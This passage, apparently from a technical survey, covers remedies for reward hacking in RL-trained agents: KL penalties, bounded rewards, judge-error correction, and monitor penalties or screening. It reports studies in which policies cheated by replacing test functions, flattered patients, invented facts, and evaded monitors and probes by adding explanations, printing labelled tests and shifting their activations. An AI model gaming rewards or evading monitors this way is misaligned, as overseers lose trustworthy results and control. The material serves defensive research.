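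KL divergence is also a crude measure of harm for agents. In the example above, learning to accept the warranty every time adds at most 2.3 to the KL divergence. A harmless change in how the agent words its reasoning might add 0.01 per token, or 50 over 5,000 tokens. A limit of 20 would prevent the harmless change and allow the harmful one. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at a low KL divergence. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several answers, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

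The most detailed tests of penalty strength for web agents come from WebRL, where the penalty had a different purpose. Qi and colleagues trained their agent in phases and wanted to stop it forgetting earlier tasks. They compared the policy with its version from the previous phase, so the limit started afresh each time and the total distance could keep growing. For each action, training aims for

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{action})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{action})} = \frac{A}{\beta},$$

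where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the previous phase's policy and $A$ is the action's advantage. If $A$ is 0.5, the target is to make the action 1.65 times as likely with $\beta = 1$ and 148 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.01$, there is practically no limit.

In tests within one phase, a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.01$ made performance worse because the agent overfitted to its current data. Values of 1 or more restricted the agent too much when it trained only on new attempts. When it also trained on stored successes from earlier phases, performance stayed high even with a strong penalty. Penalty strength therefore affected stability, but Qi and colleagues didn't measure whether it also changed how often the agent fooled the reward model.

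Some agents do well without a KL penalty. The training objective Yang and colleagues give for OpenWebRL has no KL term and only clips each update, which limits how much the policy changes at once but not how far it drifts in total. A KL penalty might have delayed the exploitation of their weakest judge, but they don't report trying one.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent exploitation. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used KL regularization in all their runs. In their standard coding experiment, the policy still learned to cheat in all ten runs that had no other protection. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but it would probably have hindered learning somewhat.

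### What the penalty does to yes-or-no verdicts

With a judge that gives a reward of 1 or 0, it is possible to work out what a KL penalty can achieve. The policy with the highest average reward minus $\beta D$ is

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every approved trajectory becomes more likely by the same factor relative to the rejected ones, whether or not it is a real success.

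Suppose the starting policy succeeds on 20 of 100 attempts at a task, and the judge approves 16 of the successes and 8 of the failures:

| Penalty strength | True success | Approved failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20% | 8% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 48% | 23% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 65% | 33% |
| $\beta$ close to 0 | 67% | 33% |

The true success rate never falls as the penalty gets weaker, but it can't rise above 67%, the judge's precision on the starting policy. Without a penalty, failures that the judge approves can replace the successes. The penalty prevents this, but it doesn't remove those failures, because it doesn't depend on whether an approved attempt succeeded.

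Real training only approximates this result. The formula also treats each task separately, but a policy uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so a trick learned on one task can transfer to another.

### When a small KL divergence isn't safe

A reward model whose scores have no upper limit creates a more serious problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can gain an enormous proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays small. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain worthless answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model scores that answer at 1,000,000. A new policy gives it once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward is about 1,000 higher, but its KL divergence is only about 0.013 and its true reward has barely changed.

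Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies always exist when the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than exponentially. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice.

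The two open reward models tested appeared to be light-tailed, although one of the tests was ambiguous. A search for texts that one of the models overrated found no good exploit. Using the best text in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

A bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. A judge that outputs yes, no or a probability can't give one run a million times the reward of another. A developer who uses the model's raw score instead loses this protection. The policy can still exploit a bounded reward in ordinary ways.

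### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If an audit has measured how often the judge is wrong, it seems natural to correct for the errors. If the errors are random, the average verdict on a run is $f + Jc$, as before, where $f$ is the false-positive rate, $J$ is 1 minus both error rates, and $c$ is the true result. Solving for $c$ gives an estimate of the true result from the verdict $r$:

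$$\hat{c} = \frac{r - f}{J}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, $J = 1 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.7$. An approved run then gets a reward of $0.8/0.7 = 1.14$, and a rejected run gets $-0.2/0.7 = -0.29$. The average reward is $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.1 \times 0.29 = 1$ for a real success and $0.2 \times 1.14 - 0.8 \times 0.29 = 0$ for a failure, which match the true rewards.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried this with desktop agents. Their judge was a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They set aside a third of their 7,560 synthetic tasks to estimate its error rates on each operating system, and trained on the rest, along with tasks from three existing datasets. These are the success rates of agents trained separately for each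 system:

| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

On average, the correction added 5.1 points over raw verdicts. On OSWorld, it contributed only 1.4 points, or about five tasks, to the total gain from 28.3% to 43.2%, and raw verdicts account for the rest. When Sumyk and Kosovan trained one agent for all three systems, the correction added only 1.6 points on average. The large gain on Windows may also be partly due to a weak baseline, since the separately trained agent with raw verdicts scored lower there than the combined one (35.7% compared with 38.3%).

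There is also little theoretical reason to expect an improvement. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes:

$$\frac{\hat{c}_i - \text{mean}(\hat{c})}{\text{std}(\hat{c})} = \frac{(r_i - \text{mean}(r))/J}{\text{std}(r)/J} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare attempts within a group, so the correction could affect their training. Their published figures for Linux imply that the judge approved 25% of failures and rejected 52% of successes. That gives a $J$ of 0.23, so the correction changed the reward for approved runs from 1 to about 3.3, and for rejected runs from 0 to about −1.1. The gap between the two rewards became more than four times as large, which could change how quickly the policy learns. They acknowledge that this kind of change doesn't alter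 the average direction of the updates, though it can affect stability. They don't report a run with raw rewards multiplied by a constant, which would test whether the larger scale explains the gain.

### A version that works with GRPO

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) recognise the problem with GRPO and avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation. They also propose a variant that needs only the false-negative rate $m$ and weights approved attempts by $m$ and rejected attempts by $-(1-m)$. With $m = 0.1$, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9, so the policy learns mostly from rejections.

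In mathematics training with a rule-based checker, they estimated $m$ by sending a sample of the rejected answers to a small second model. This variant raised the average accuracy of four small models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Using the second model's verdicts without the new weights helped only one of the four. If the errors are random, the uncorrected updates already point in the right direction on average. The gain probably comes from side effects of the new weights, such as how they interact with small batches and clipping.

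The correction can add noise because it divides every reward by $J$, which magnifies the rewards when $J$ is small. Cai and colleagues found that overestimating the error rates made results worse. The variant was less sensitive to overestimation because it does not divide by $J$.

Neither version prevents exploitation. Suppose the judge approves every failure that ends with a certain confident message. In the example with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, each of these failures gets a reward of 1.14, while a real success gets 1.00 on average because the judge rejects some successes. The exploit still gets more reward than doing the task, as it did before the correction, when the rewards were 1.00 and 0.90. Estimating a separate false-positive rate for runs that end with this message doesn't help either. If the judge approves all of them, its verdict doesn't distinguish successes from failures,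 and $J$ is zero or negative.

Cai and colleagues describe the remaining error as a covariance. Among runs with the same true result, the judge scores some kinds of behaviour higher than others, and subtracting a constant can't change that. They tested errors that depended on answer format, using a simulated checker that rejected 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others. Without a correction, training lowered average accuracy to 17.6%. With one, average accuracy was 31% to 32%. However, the checker approved 20% of wrong answers in every format, so the policy had no dependable way to get a wrong answer approved.

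The error rates also change during training, as Sumyk and Kosovan point out, so a correction based on the starting policy's rates goes out of date.

### Penalising or discarding suspicious runs

A monitor is a second model that looks for signs of exploitation. When it flags a run, the developer can either reduce the reward or leave the run out of the update, which is called screening. The table shows what each choice does to a group of eight attempts containing two correct purchases, one warranty run that the judge wrongly approved, and five plain failures:

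| Treatment of the warranty run | Correct purchases | Warranty run | Plain failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Penalty of 1 (reward 0) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 2 (reward −1) | +1.46 | −1.88 | −0.21 |
| Screening | +1.58 | No update | −0.63 |

A penalty of 1 has the same effect as requiring a second judge to agree. With a larger penalty, exploitation scores lower than honest failure. Screening doesn't directly discourage accepting the warranty, and every warranty run that the monitor misses still gets rewarded.

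Wong and colleagues compared these options using a 4-billion-parameter policy that wrote programs and could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and the standard penalty for being flagged as cheating was 3. They calculated that with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25 if 35% of such attempts succeed.

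The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let $s$ be the success rate of honest attempts, $P$ the penalty as a multiple of the reward for success, and $q$ the monitor's accuracy on both honest and dishonest attempts. Honesty pays better when $s - (1-q)P > 1 - qP$, or

$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-s}{2P}.$$

With $P = 1$, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time if honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, and more than 90% of the time if they succeed 20% of the time. Doubling the penalty lowers the 90% threshold to 70%. This suggests using easier tasks or larger penalties when the monitor is weak. Easier tasks reduced cheating even without a monitor. The policy cheated in 60% of runs on problems it could initially solve about half the time, compared with 100% on problems it could solve 20% of the time.

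The rule assumes that a monitor's errors are random, and Wong and colleagues' real monitors did worse than it predicts. The researchers also simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the policy had no pattern of errors to exploit. With the standard real monitors, most runs still ended in cheating.

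### How policies evade a monitor

The policy evaded a language-model monitor with fairly simple tricks. Among cheating programs, the share followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% without the monitor to 29% with it, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. In three of these runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the monitor and by 30% to 34% for three other models not used in training. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy also misled judges that had never rewarded it.

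Wong and colleagues also tested probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations. Under a penalty, the policy first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Later, its activations changed in ways that made the probe less accurate. Screening prevented this change in the activations, but the policy could still exploit the probe's original mistakes. Screening had no advantage over penalties when the monitor was a language model.

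Larger penalties suppressed the cheating more effectively than small or infrequent ones, which didn't stop it. But with the largest penalty, set in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the policy produced almost only incorrect programs. The penalty made up so much of the reward that avoiding it mattered more than solving the problems.

A smaller 2025 benchmark of the same interventions, with three runs per setting, also found that inaccurate monitors did harm. Penalties prevented cheating more reliably than screening, but at the same monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening scored about 2 points higher on the honest task. Screening could also fail suddenly. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of the attempts, and the cheating programs it missed came to dominate the remaining data.

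In that benchmark, a probe-based penalty stopped the cheating completely, which seems to contradict the later result. The probes' training data probably explains the difference. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, while Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on other tasks. When they trained a probe on examples of the loophole, it suppressed cheating too. Training on such examples helps only with exploits that a developer has already found.

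Wong and colleagues applied their findings to two other tasks, using easier problems, more sensitive monitors, and either a stronger model or screening with a probe. In medical chat, where the policy had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, both the language model monitor and the probe reduced this behavior to the level seen in training without the faulty reward. In biography writing, where the policy invented facts, the language model monitor worked but the probe hardly did. The probe had caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged during the policy's training.

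One recommendation is to accept more false alarms in order to catch more exploitation. Suppose a judge approves 16 successes and 8 failures. A cautious monitor that flags 75% of the failures and 10% of the successes raises precision from 67% to 88%. A more sensitive monitor that flags 90% of the failures and 25% of the successes raises it to 94%, but removes four successes. The more sensitive monitor may be a good choice if the remaining failures all use the same trick, and a poor one if successes are already rare.

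These experiments used one small model that wrote single answers without reasoning first, so they are only a rough guide to web agents. It seems sensible to start by having a strong model check evidence the agent can't write, such as the final order page, and treating the runs it flags as failures. Larger penalties are worth trying only if exploitation continues.

### Matching the remedy to the error

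| Remedy | Error it addresses | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty or early stopping | Errors that grow as the policy moves away from its starting point | Failures that the judge already approves, and exploits that need only a small change |
| Bounded reward | Rare runs with extreme scores | Ordinary false positives |
| Noise correction | Random errors at known, stable rates, if the algorithm doesn't normalise rewards within groups | All systematic errors |
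| Penalty for flagged runs | Exploits that the monitor recognises | Exploits that also fool the monitor, and good runs penalised by mistake |
| Screening of flagged runs | Recognisable exploits, when penalties would do too much harm or the monitor is a probe | Rewards for every exploit that the monitor misses |
| Easier tasks | False positives that earn large advantages because real successes are rare | The judge's errors themselves |
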